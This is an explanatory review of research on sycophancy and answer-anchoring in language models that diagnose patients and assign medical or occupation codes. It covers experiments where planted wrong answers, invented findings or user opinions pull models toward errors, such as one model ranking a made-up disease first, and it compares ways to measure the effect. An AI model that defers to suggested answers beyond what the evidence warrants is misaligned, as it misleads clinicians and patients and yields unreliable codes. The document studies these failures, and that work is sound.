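# Sycophancy and answer-anchoring in AI models used for coding and diagnosis

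## How models assign codes and diagnoses, and how suggested answers reach them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can match a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis, a hospital note to a billing code, a survey answer to an occupation, or a newspaper article to a topic. The text they receive often already contains somebody's answer, such as a doctor's opinion or a code left in the file by an earlier coder. Models tend to move towards that answer, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model follows what a person seems to believe or want, and anchoring when the mere presence of the answer is enough to shift the model's output.

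*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation with Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that anyone can download. Gemma received a patient's symptoms, adapted from a medical exam question, and ranked the correct diagnosis first in a list of five. A second model, playing the patient, replied that it believed the diagnosis was "Vorliera syndrome", a name taken from a pool of made-up diseases, but added no new symptom or test result. In its next reply, Gemma ranked Vorliera syndrome first. Gemma ended up adopting an invented disease in half of such conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did under the same conditions.

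### What a model does when it classifies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. In a classification task, the prompt contains the instructions, the case and often a list of options, and the tokens the model generates name a category. If *x* is the case and *s* is a suggestion in the prompt, the model's answer comes from P(*y* | *x*, *s*), the probability of each category *y* given both, instead of P(*y* | *x*). The model has no separate channel for evidence, so a temperature reading and a colleague's hunch both arrive as tokens, and how much each one changes the answer depends on what the model learned in training.

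*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) uses versions of a prompt that can differ by only one sentence. Each version tells the model to think step by step and finish with a letter, then gives a question and lettered options. Some versions then add a sentence such as "The correct answer is D."

A prompt can include an instruction to ignore suggestions. One template in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) contains a patient's age, sex and findings, a set of lettered diagnoses, and an instruction to disregard prior assessments and any diagnosis in the source file. Such an instruction doesn't remove any suggestions from the input. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that a GPT-4 assistant was sometimes swayed by a clinician's answers even after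 being explicitly instructed to disregard them.

A model may change its answer between two runs of an identical prompt, so a changed answer after a suggestion is weak evidence by itself that the suggestion caused the change. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured this random variation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before the visible response). They took 444 questions that the model had answered correctly and asked them again with no suggestion. Of the repeat answers, 20.5% were wrong, and 5.2% were the specific wrong option that the researchers had chosen to suggest. When the prompt asserted that option, the model chose it 86.0% of the time, so the effect of the suggestion was 80.8 percentage points.

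A language model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and finally on human preferences. In this last stage, called preference training, people rate or compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings reflect what people liked, which was not necessarily true. Everett and colleagues suggest this as a reason for sycophancy, since raters may favour agreement and flattery, and experiments have given this idea some support.

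### Four classification tasks and how far experts agree on them

The task researchers have studied most is diagnosis from a vignette, a short written case with a history, examination findings and test results. The model either picks from a few options or writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of candidates. Doctors do not find this easy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 US physicians worked through vignettes, and those with only conventional resources, such as medical reference sites and web search, averaged 75%. The marking scheme covered the differential, the evidence for and against it, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The score reflects expert marking rather than agreement between doctors, but it gives an idea of how much room a suggestion has to help or harm.

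Medical coding turns a finished note into codes for billing and statistics. The American scheme for diagnoses, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 codes arranged as a tree. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes how people use it. The coder looks up a term in an alphabetical index, follows it to a place in the tree, checks that no more specific code applies, and consults 115 pages of official guidelines on which codes to combine and in what order. An inpatient case takes about half an hour. The word "sepsis" alone appears 39 times, across several chapters. A22.7 is right if the cause is anthrax, and T81.44 if the sepsis followed a procedure. A single note can need up to 12 codes, according to *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025), and a wrong code may differ from the right one by a single character. For example,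 I11.0 means hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and I11.9 means the same disease without heart failure.

How often two medical coders agree is hard to establish. Motzfeldt and colleagues cite a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 for MDACE, a public set of coded hospital charts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But that figure measures agreement after the annotators had settled their disputes, and two coders working independently would presumably agree less.

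Occupation coding uses a much smaller scheme but is, if anything, harder. Large health studies ask people what they do for a living and convert the answers into codes, which researchers then link to hazards such as welding fumes. The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) has 390 groups at its most detailed level in the 1988 version and 436 in the 2008 version. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) notes that job descriptions are often only two to four words long and sometimes misspelt, and that no single correct code exists outside the scheme's own examples. On the paper's 36,062 job descriptions from the AsiaLymph study, expert coders agreed with one another 51 to 56% of the time. For earlier studies, the paper gives ranges that start at 42 or 44% and end at 71 or 89%, depending on the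 passage. Even the same coder may give one description different codes on different days.

Codebook labelling is the research version of the task. A team writes down its categories, from two or three to several dozen, with a definition and examples for each, and then someone labels every text in the collection. No general agreement rate exists, because each team writes its own codebook. Models now do much of this labelling, including in research on models. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1 label whether a piece of text mentioned a planted suggestion, using a written rubric with worked examples. Its labels matched a person's on 97% of 100 items, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.94. Such a result is attainable with two sharply defined categories, but it would be a mistake to expect it with 436 occupations described in three words each.

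These rates make it harder to call a suggestion wrong. If two experts code a job differently nearly half the time, a model that replaces its own code with a suggested one may have exchanged one defensible answer for another.

### How suggestions get into the prompt

The simplest way for a suggested answer to reach a model is for the user to state it. In one arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians worked out their own answers first and then pasted them into the system with the vignette, so the model received the doctor's answer before producing its own. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, repeated this setup on a larger scale, with some expert differentials and some misleading ones. Patients also suggest diagnoses, though less formally. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health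 Consultations* simulates consultations in which the patient arrives with a mistaken self-diagnosis.

Sometimes the model has to judge the suggested answer itself. Auditors and insurers check codes that someone has already assigned, and Yuan and colleagues define this as a separate task, clinical code verification, in which the model reads a note and accepts or rejects each of a set of candidate codes. Hiding the existing code can't prevent anchoring here, because the model has to see the code to judge it.

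Errors can also spread when clinicians copy text from one progress note to the next. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe how a mistaken diagnosis can be copied until it reads as confirmed history. Models that write notes can add errors of their own. If a patient keeps asking whether their cancer has come back, a doctor may write that recurrence is unlikely only to address the question, and a model summarising the note may list recurrence as a possibility under active consideration.

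Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a diagnosis suggested in a patient's record carries over into an AI-written summary. They took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research archive of patient records, and had one model rewrite a passage in each record. They then made a second version of the passage that added a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record, worded as an open possibility. Another model, Gemma-4-26B, summarised the hospital stay from each version. The added diagnosis carried over into the summary in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not, but this difference was not statistically significant. Rates for other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

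The summaries almost always kept the hedge, and at most 0.6% of them stated the planted condition as fact. The planted diagnoses could still affect care, though. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were truly unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had carried over, and the clinician thought 5 of the 7 were likely to prompt needless tests or a change in care. Missing the hedge can also cause coding errors, because coders in American outpatient care must leave suspected conditions uncoded. A reader who misses the word "possible" will assign a code that the rules forbid. Liu and colleagues measured summaries, not codes, so their results don't show how often a model makes this mistake.

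A shortlist of codes is a suggestion, even if no person made it. The full ICD-10-CM scheme would fill more than a million tokens, too much for most models to process at once, so a search step usually narrows the options first. Motzfeldt and colleagues' system retrieves ten index terms for each relevant snippet of a note. Yuan and colleagues start with a code the model has proposed and add its neighbours in the tree and index, typically some tens of candidates. Occupation coding can use a similar search. A longer list is more likely to contain the right code, but it also contains more nearly right codes, which are the hardest to reject.

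Finally, a suggested answer can reach the model through earlier messages in the conversation. When a user sends a second message, the model normally processes the whole exchange again, including its own first answer and the user's objection. An opinion stated once therefore stays in the input for every later reply unless the user starts a new conversation, which Everett and colleagues told their participants to do between cases.

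### Anchoring in people

"Sycophancy" is a poor word for a model's movement towards a shortlist or a copied note, because neither expresses anyone's wishes. "Anchoring", a term from psychology, fits better. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The number affected the estimates even though everyone could see that it carried no information. Paying people for accuracy did not remove the effect.

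A model that drifts towards whatever code is in its prompt behaves similarly, and Everett and colleagues describe anchoring in both directions, with the clinician anchoring on the model's answer or the model on the clinician's. They designed their trial partly with radiology in mind, where earlier studies had found that showing an AI reading first pulled the radiologist's judgment towards it. The term describes the model's behaviour, but the psychological explanation does not automatically carry over. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, which can leave a numerical estimate partway between the anchor and the truth. There is no diagnosis halfway between two diseases, so in a model the partial movement shows only in the probabilities.

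### Exam questions as a test bed

Most of the experiments use questions from medical exams or questions written in the same style. The best-known set, MedQA, uses vignettes like those of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, usually with one correct answer and three wrong ones. MedMCQA comes from Indian postgraduate entrance exams, and MedXpertQA is a harder set with ten options per question. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) takes 10,932 questions from these three sets and two others. For every wrong option, a model wrote a false sentence supporting it, which produced 48,889 sentences. Linzmayer and Elhadad reused 8,627 of the questions.

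Benchmark questions are practical for testing the effect of suggested answers because they come with an answer key, a program can mark the responses, and the same question can be run thousands of times with and without a suggestion. Current models also do well enough that a drop is easy to see. Without a suggestion, GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, correctly answered 89.6% of the MedQA portion and 58.5% of the MedXpertQA portion.

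The questions are tidier than clinical work, but they have flaws. Clinicians who reviewed a sample for Zhou and colleagues were satisfied in only 84.3% of reviews that the keyed answer still held after the false sentence was added. About 7% of the questions that Linzmayer and Elhadad used refer to an X-ray or photograph that the text-only version lacks. Published exam questions may also be in a model's training text, which is why Everett and colleagues used unreleased cases. Multiple-choice questions also always list the right answer, whereas the shortlist a coder gets from searching 70,000 codes may not include it.

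## Telling sycophancy and anchoring apart from justified deference

A model may be justified in changing its answer after a suggestion. If a consultant who is usually right names a diagnosis, a sensible colleague gives the opinion some weight and sometimes changes their mind. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who comes to believe a doctor's diagnosis, which should not count as sycophancy. We can call a model's change of answer a fault only if we know roughly how much the answer should have changed and what caused the change.

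### Three reasons to move towards a suggested answer

*Justified deference* is moving towards a suggested answer as far as the suggester's reliability warrants. *Sycophancy* is moving further towards an answer than a person's reliability justifies, because that person seems to hold or want it. *Anchoring* is moving towards an answer because it was in the input, regardless of who supplied it or what anyone said about it. These definitions describe behaviour, so they don't require a theory of what a model wants. A single reply can contain all three. For example, a model may move towards a diagnosis partly because the doctor who suggested it has a good record, further because the doctor is the user, and further still because the name of the disease is in the text.

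Researchers often use the words more loosely. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to change a factual answer in response to a user's opinion, so changes for the better count too. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts any retreat from the first answer under pressure as sycophancy, even when a model corrects its own mistake after an objection.

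In medicine, "anchoring" also means a clinician holding on to their own first hypothesis. *CLIMB* (2026) uses the term this way for simulated patients with two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose symptoms came up first in the consultation about twice as often as the other. Nobody had suggested a diagnosis, so this effect is different from being influenced by an answer in the prompt, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

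### Tests that separate the three

Each of the three, acting alone, would respond differently to a change in the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Sycophancy | Anchoring | Justified deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the answer, instead of an equally reliable stranger | Moves further | No difference | No difference |
| The same speaker has a better record | No difference | No difference | Moves further |
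| Nobody gives the answer, but it is still in the text | No movement | Same movement | Little or none |
| The prompt names the answer and denies it | None, or away from it | Still towards it | None, or away from it |

Presenting a suggested answer without attributing it to anyone helps separate anchoring from sycophancy, because the model has nobody to agree with. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı came close to this test in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026). They gave five chatbots 200 dental cases, half of them with images, and repeated each case with a wrong diagnosis added in two wordings. In one, the finding "is thought to be associated with" the wrong diagnosis, and in the other, a radiologist had stated that the finding was consistent with it. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with no suggestion to 35.5% with the radiologist's.

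The impersonal wording also lowered accuracy in all five models, which is hard to explain as sycophancy, although "is thought" hints that someone holds the view. Naming the radiologist multiplied the odds of following the wrong diagnosis by 2.92. This increase could be due to sycophancy or justified deference, since a radiologist's opinion deserves more weight than an anonymous one.

Attributing a wrong answer to a speaker can also weaken its influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a wrong answer with no source shifted GPT-5.4 towards it by 53 percentage points. The shift was 71 points when an authority gave the answer and only 4 when a patient did, so GPT-5.4 clearly does not just agree with whoever speaks. It is harder to tell whether the 53-point shift is anchoring or justified deference. In an exam-style prompt, an unattributed sentence saying which answer is correct may read like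 part of the answer key, which would be reasonable to trust.

Researchers can separate sycophancy from justified deference by attributing the same opinion to different speakers, without giving the model a reason to trust one more than another. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities in tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third party's opinion, or the same opinion in the user's own voice. The study measured movement in log-odds, a scale on which going from 50% to 73% is a step of 1. GPT-4o-mini moved 0.32 towards the opinion when it came from the third party, and attributing it to the user added only 0.08, for a total of 0.40. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, moved slightly away from the third party's opinion, but attributing it to the user added 0.62, for a total of 0.55. The two totals are fairly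 similar, but sycophancy explains Llama's movement and only a small part of GPT-4o-mini's.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a similar comparison on newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They added a wrong answer to general-knowledge questions and varied its source. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

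In one condition, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader, never the user, would see the answer. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by about as much as before, so seeking the reader's approval explains little of the shift. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly ordinary updating on new information, with too much weight on the user's word. The extra shift when a belief comes from the user rather than a neutral third party still fits the narrow definition of sycophancy, but it is the smaller part of the effect.

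Researchers can distinguish anchoring from justified deference with a prompt that names an answer and denies it, for example by listing a diagnosis as already ruled out. The denial gives the model a reason to move away from that answer, so any movement towards it is anchoring.

In a related test, an experimenter presents an arbitrary number that nobody endorses. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, and scored the answers on an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the answers followed it completely. People score about 0.49. The model scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. These high scores don't necessarily show extreme anchoring, because repeating the number may be sensible when the model has nothing else to go on. Testing the model on questions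 where it has partial knowledge would settle the matter, but the study has not yet done this.

A model with only partial knowledge should give up a weakly held answer more easily than a firm one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and gave in when they were unsure, even if they were right. That pattern alone is consistent with both anchoring and justified deference. Telling them apart requires working out how much weight a given suggestion should get.

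### When a switch is right

Suppose a model must choose among *k* options. Before any suggestion it gives option A the probability P(A) and option B the lower probability P(B). Somebody then suggests B. This person is right with probability *r* and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other *k* − 1 options. If B is the true answer, the chance that the person says "B" is *r*. If A is the true answer, the chance is (1 − *r*)/(*k* − 1). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B against A by the ratio of these two chances:

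new odds of B against A = [P(B)/P(A)] × [*r*(*k* − 1)/(1 − *r*)]

B overtakes A when these odds exceed 1, so the model should switch when

*r*(*k* − 1)/(1 − *r*) > P(A)/P(B).

Suppose there are four options, with P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.3, and the other two sharing the remaining 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the model should switch to B when 3*r*/(1 − *r*) is greater than 2, or *r* is above 0.4. If the suggester is right 70% of the time, 3*r*/(1 − *r*) is 7. B's probability rises to 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75, and A's falls to 0.21.

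Someone who is right 40% of the time is wrong more often than not. The threshold can still be as low as 0.4 because their wrong answers are spread over three options, while their right answers all fall on one. A suggestion from someone below the threshold can also be evidence. With *r* = 0.35, the model should keep A as its answer, now at 0.51, but raise B from 0.30 to 0.41. With *r* = 0.25, the suggester is guessing, so the probabilities should not change.

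For two options, this rule is the weighted majority vote, which *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) credits to papers from the early 1980s. *Cheaper and Better* (2015), on combining answers from paid online workers, gives the version for more options. It weights each worker's vote by an expression equivalent to the logarithm of *r*(*k* − 1)/(1 − *r*). The paper warns that this weight grows without limit as *r* approaches 1, so overrating a very good suggester can do a lot of damage.

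In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared a model with this kind of ideal. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to pick a city's latitude from two options. They then told it another model's answer and accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could set both as they liked.

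When there are two options and an adviser disagrees with you, you should switch if the adviser's accuracy is higher than your own confidence. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and should never change the answer. But when Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, it switched to such an adviser's answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the cut-offs should have been 0.6 and 0.7, but they were 0.92 and 0.96. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Gemma did give more weight to more accurate advisers, but it still deferred far too much.

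The rule depends on assumptions that coding and diagnosis often break. Real coders confuse neighbouring codes, so the least realistic assumption, especially in a large scheme, is that errors are spread evenly. In an occupation scheme with 390 groups, that assumption gives a coder who is right half the time a factor of 389, so the model would have to drop its own code, A, for the coder's code, B, even if it thought A 300 times as likely. A better factor is the rate at which the coder writes B when B is right, divided by the rate at which they write B when A is right. If those rates are 50% and 20%, the factor is only 2.5.

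The rule also assumes that the suggester's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both have read the same misleading sentence in a note, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The model's own probabilities also have to be realistic. The chatbots that Geduk and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 89.6% on cases where they were right 58.8% of the time. An overconfident model that applied the rule would keep its own answer too often. With four options, a model that gives its own answer, A, a probability of 0.9 and the suggested answer, B, 0.05 should switch only if the suggester is right more than 86% of the time. If the realistic probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, it should switch even if the suggester is right just over half the time.

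### Hard cases

Suppose a senior physician who is right 80% of the time suggests a diagnosis that happens to be wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model's update should be judged by the support available at the time, because the model doesn't know the correct answer. On that view, a model that follows the physician may have deferred correctly and still given a wrong answer. The deference becomes sycophancy if the model shifts toward the physician's diagnosis more than the physician's record warrants because of who is speaking.

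Some evidence suggests that models respond to more than a speaker's reliability. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, added a wrong answer to medical questions, either as "I think" or as the opinion of a self-described medical expert. The expert wording raised the adjusted sycophancy score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.04 to 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 0.10 to 0.31 for Mistral Large 3. This could be justified deference, since experts are more reliable. But when the researchers moved the description of the expert into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the leading models became much more resistant to the wrong answer. The claimed expertise was the same, so reliability cannot explain the difference.

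On general factual questions, Seo and colleagues found that accuracy varied by at most 0.02 depending on whether users claimed expertise in the subject, expertise in another field or no expertise. A prompt saying "we think the answer is X" cut average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28, although "we" adds no evidence. That prompt also asked "What do we think the answer is?", so some models may simply have reported the opinion stated in it.

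When a model moves towards a code left in a file by an unknown earlier coder, whether that is anchoring or justified deference depends on how accurate such codes usually are. Agreement rates between coders give only a rough idea of accuracy, because two coders can agree on a wrong code. An auditor could do better by checking a sample of old codes, working out how often coders confuse each pair of codes, and comparing the model's movement with those rates. A model also gives a diagnosis too much weight if it treats one opinion copied through five progress notes as five separate opinions.

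Sometimes a person wants a particular answer without believing it is correct. If a hospital manager asks whether an admission could carry a better-paid code, the request provides almost no evidence about the patient. It therefore justifies almost no change in the model's answer, and nearly all of any change it causes is sycophancy.

A model's preference for the first option in a list is a borderline case. Every option is present in the input, so presence alone cannot explain the preference. It comes from the option's position, which makes it similar to anchoring. It is certainly not sycophancy, and if the order is arbitrary, it is not justified deference either. But many lists come from a search step that puts the best match first, which makes the order evidence. If the top result is right 60% of the time, a model should favour it. Shuffling the list and telling the model that it has been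 shuffled removes this justification, so any remaining preference for the first position is an error.

### The objection to tests with only wrong suggestions

Many experiments plant only wrong suggestions. Christophe and colleagues try every wrong option in turn, and Geduk and colleagues never suggest the right diagnosis. A model therefore gets the best possible score by ignoring every suggestion and loses marks if it gives a doctor's opinion its proper weight, even though nothing in the prompt shows that the suggestions are always wrong. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) addressed an early form of this problem in training, where models that learned only to resist persuasion overcorrected and became worse at accepting good corrections.

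Shapira and colleagues tested models with a mix of wrong and right suggestions. They gave the right ones on questions the model had first answered incorrectly. When the suggestions came from a user, Claude Opus 5 adopted them 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from an expert, a textbook or a tool, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. A hospital that chose Opus 5 because it adopts users' answers less often would also get a model that seldom accepts a correction from a reliable source.

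*Check My Work?* (2025), a study of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in a simulated classroom, found that mentioning the right answer raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points and mentioning a wrong one lowered it by as much. If a model's gain and loss are equal, suggestions raise its overall accuracy whenever more than half of them are right. A test that used only wrong suggestions would measure the loss but not the gain.

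One approach is to include correct suggestions as a control, as Linzmayer and Elhadad, and Seo and colleagues, do. This reveals when a model ignores all suggestions. A model that copies every suggestion will do very well on the correct ones, so results on correct and incorrect suggestions have to be read together. Across 14 open models, Seo and colleagues found that larger ones gave up correct answers less often but were no better at recovering from their own errors, a difference that a single rate of changed answers would have hidden.

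Varying the stated reliability of the source is a stronger reply, because it gives the model a reason to trust some suggestions more than others. Shapira and colleagues told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed the source more often when the percentage was higher. That shows some sensible deference, but not whether the models deferred by the right amount. The comparison by Kumaran and colleagues is valuable because it uses Bayes' rule to calculate that amount. Gemma deferred more than the rule justified, even when the advice was worthless.

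Researchers also restrict the test to questions that the model answers correctly alone, reasoning that it needed no help with them. But switching from a correct answer can still be justified. A model can answer correctly with only a 0.6 probability of being right, and in the worked example it should still have switched for a suggester with *r* = 0.7. Selecting the correct answers relies on knowledge that the model did not have. It also includes lucky guesses, which may change on a second run without any suggestion. The restriction works better if it also requires the model to be confident.

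The objection is weakest when the suggestion is almost certainly false. No realistic value of *r* could justify ranking an invented disease such as "Vorliera syndrome" first. But when competent doctors suggest plausible diagnoses, a test with only wrong suggestions measures the harm that bad advice does, and cannot by itself show that the model trusted the doctor too much.

### Four measures and their weaknesses

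These experiments often use four measures, under various names. The table applies them to two invented models, X and Y. Each model answers the same 100 four-option questions twice, once without a suggestion and once with a wrong option suggested. Without the suggestion, each model answers 80 questions correctly and, on 5 others, chooses the wrong option that is later suggested.

| Measure | Formula | Model X | Model Y |
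|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss | accuracy without the suggestion − accuracy with it | 80 − 60 = 20 points | 80 − 60 = 20 points |
| Uptake above base rate | share choosing the suggested option with the suggestion − share choosing it without | 30 − 5 = 25 points | 10 − 5 = 5 points |
| Regressive flip rate | answers that went from right to wrong ÷ answers right at first | 22/80 = 27.5% | 30/80 = 37.5% |
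| Share of errors that match the suggestion | wrong answers equal to the suggestion ÷ all wrong answers, both with the suggestion present | 30/40 = 75% | 10/40 = 25% |

Both models lose 20 points of accuracy, but for different reasons. X shifts toward the suggested answer, while Y's answers vary whenever a sentence is added to the prompt. Y changes 30 right answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to right ones, so its regressive flip rate is higher than X's even though the suggestion has little effect on which answers it picks. Fixing X would involve changing how it treats other people's opinions, while Y needs to become more consistent.

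Accuracy loss is the easiest of the four measures to understand, but it reveals the least about the cause and requires an answer key. Uptake can be measured without an answer key, so it is useful for occupation coding, where experts often disagree about the right code. But high uptake is a fault only if the suggestions did not justify it, and uptake alone can't show whether they did.

The regressive flip rate counts random changes as well as those the suggestion caused, so it needs a repeat run without a suggestion for comparison. Papers also define it differently. Seo and colleagues use the formula in the table and call the result the sycophancy rate. Geduk and colleagues count only flips to the suggested diagnosis, and use a separate measure, error-alignment sycophancy, for cases the model first got wrong. In their example, the patient has an ameloblastoma, and the model first answers odontogenic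 myxoma, then switches to central giant cell granuloma after that diagnosis is suggested. These two rates can't be added together because one is a share of the cases the model first got right and the other is a share of those it got wrong. As worded, the error-alignment rate also includes cases where the model named the suggested diagnosis before anyone suggested it.

Christophe and colleagues try to correct for the random changes. For questions the model first answered correctly, they take the share of trials in which it switches to the suggested wrong option, then subtract an allowance based on how often it switches to some other wrong option. The idea is sound, but the subtraction can take away too much, because the starting figure is a share of all trials while the allowance is a share of only those in which the model left the right answer. For Llama-1B with the expert wording, the adjusted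 score is 0.00, even though their figures imply that about two thirds of the switches away from the right answer went to the suggested option, roughly four times as many as to either of the other wrong ones.

The share of errors that match the suggestion also needs a baseline. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compares it with 33.3%, the share expected if errors fell evenly on three wrong options, and finds 46.7% for the least affected model and 81.0% for the most affected. But the researchers chose the most tempting wrong option in each case as the patient's belief, so the models would probably have picked it for more than a third of their errors anyway. A fairer baseline would be the share of errors that fall on the same option in consultations without the mistaken belief. For the invented models, that baseline is 5 errors out of 20, or 25%,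 and Y's share remains 25%.

All four measures record only the final choice, so they don't detect when a model keeps its diagnosis but becomes less sure of it. The Pander Score of Botas and colleagues is meant to capture these partial shifts. Other models read each prompt and reply and estimate how strongly each supports a claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's support on the user's, measured in log-odds, so a score of 20 means that replies move about a fifth as far as the user does. In conversation, current flagship models range from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted, the range is 17 to 70, and Fable 5 scores 19. Requests to assign a code are also tasks, so the second range may be the better guide to coding.

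A score of zero is a sensible target only if the user's opinion carries no information. Botas and colleagues try to ensure this by choosing claims on which users are unlikely to know more than the model and by removing prompts that contain new evidence. A doctor who has just examined the patient knows more than the model, so in that case the right score is above zero.

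## What happens when a prompt asserts a wrong diagnosis

The simplest way to test the effect of a suggested diagnosis is to give a model an exam question twice, once as published and once with an added sentence that favours a wrong answer. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues did this in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024), using 1,273 MedQA questions and six models. They wrote seven sentences, each imitating a bias known to mislead doctors, and inserted a wrong answer into each one. GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, got 72.7% of the unaltered questions right. Its score fell to 67.9% when the added sentence described a recent patient with similar symptoms whose diagnosis was the wrong answer, and to 62.7% when the sentence was a claim that doctors usually make that diagnosis. Telling GPT-4 that it was initially confident in the wrong answer made almost no difference.

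Across the six models, scores fell furthest when the prompt claimed that most colleagues believed the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 scored 49.7% without this claim and 23.9% with it. But some of the claims tested also give some reason to accept the answer, since a diagnosis that doctors usually make in such cases is more likely to be right. Researchers have to test the effect of giving a reason separately from the effect of simply naming an answer to find out how much each contributes.

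### A bare answer compared with an invented finding

Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 questions to compare *answer cues*, which name an answer without giving a reason, with *evidence cues*, which offer a factual claim in support of an answer. Each question had five versions. One was unchanged, and the other four each added one sentence after the options: a true answer cue, a false answer cue, a true evidence cue, or a false evidence cue. The two false cues for a question pointed to the same wrong option and had the same kind of source, either an authority (such as a guideline), the patient, or nobody.

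On a psychiatric question, for example, the evidence cue was a claim that revised guidelines had cut the minimum length of a manic episode, normally a week, to five days. The matching answer cue was "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B."

Three models each answered every version once. R1-14B is the small reasoning model described earlier, gpt-oss-120b is a larger open model from 2025, and GPT-5.4 is a commercial model from March 2026. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the false option and the percentage it answered correctly.

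| Model | False option, no cue | False option, evidence cue | False option, answer cue | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, false evidence cue | Accuracy, false answer cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 | 47.4 | 19.6 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 42.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 | 78.1 | 65.3 | 44.0 |

All three models followed a bare false answer more often than invented evidence. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, the strongest model, at 27.2 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for gpt-oss-120b and 10.5 for R1-14B. GPT-5.4 was much better than R1-14B at rejecting invented evidence, but its advantage was only about half as large against bare answers. Of the 6,735 questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly without either cue, it switched to the false option on 16.6% when given invented evidence and on 43.5% when given a bare answer.

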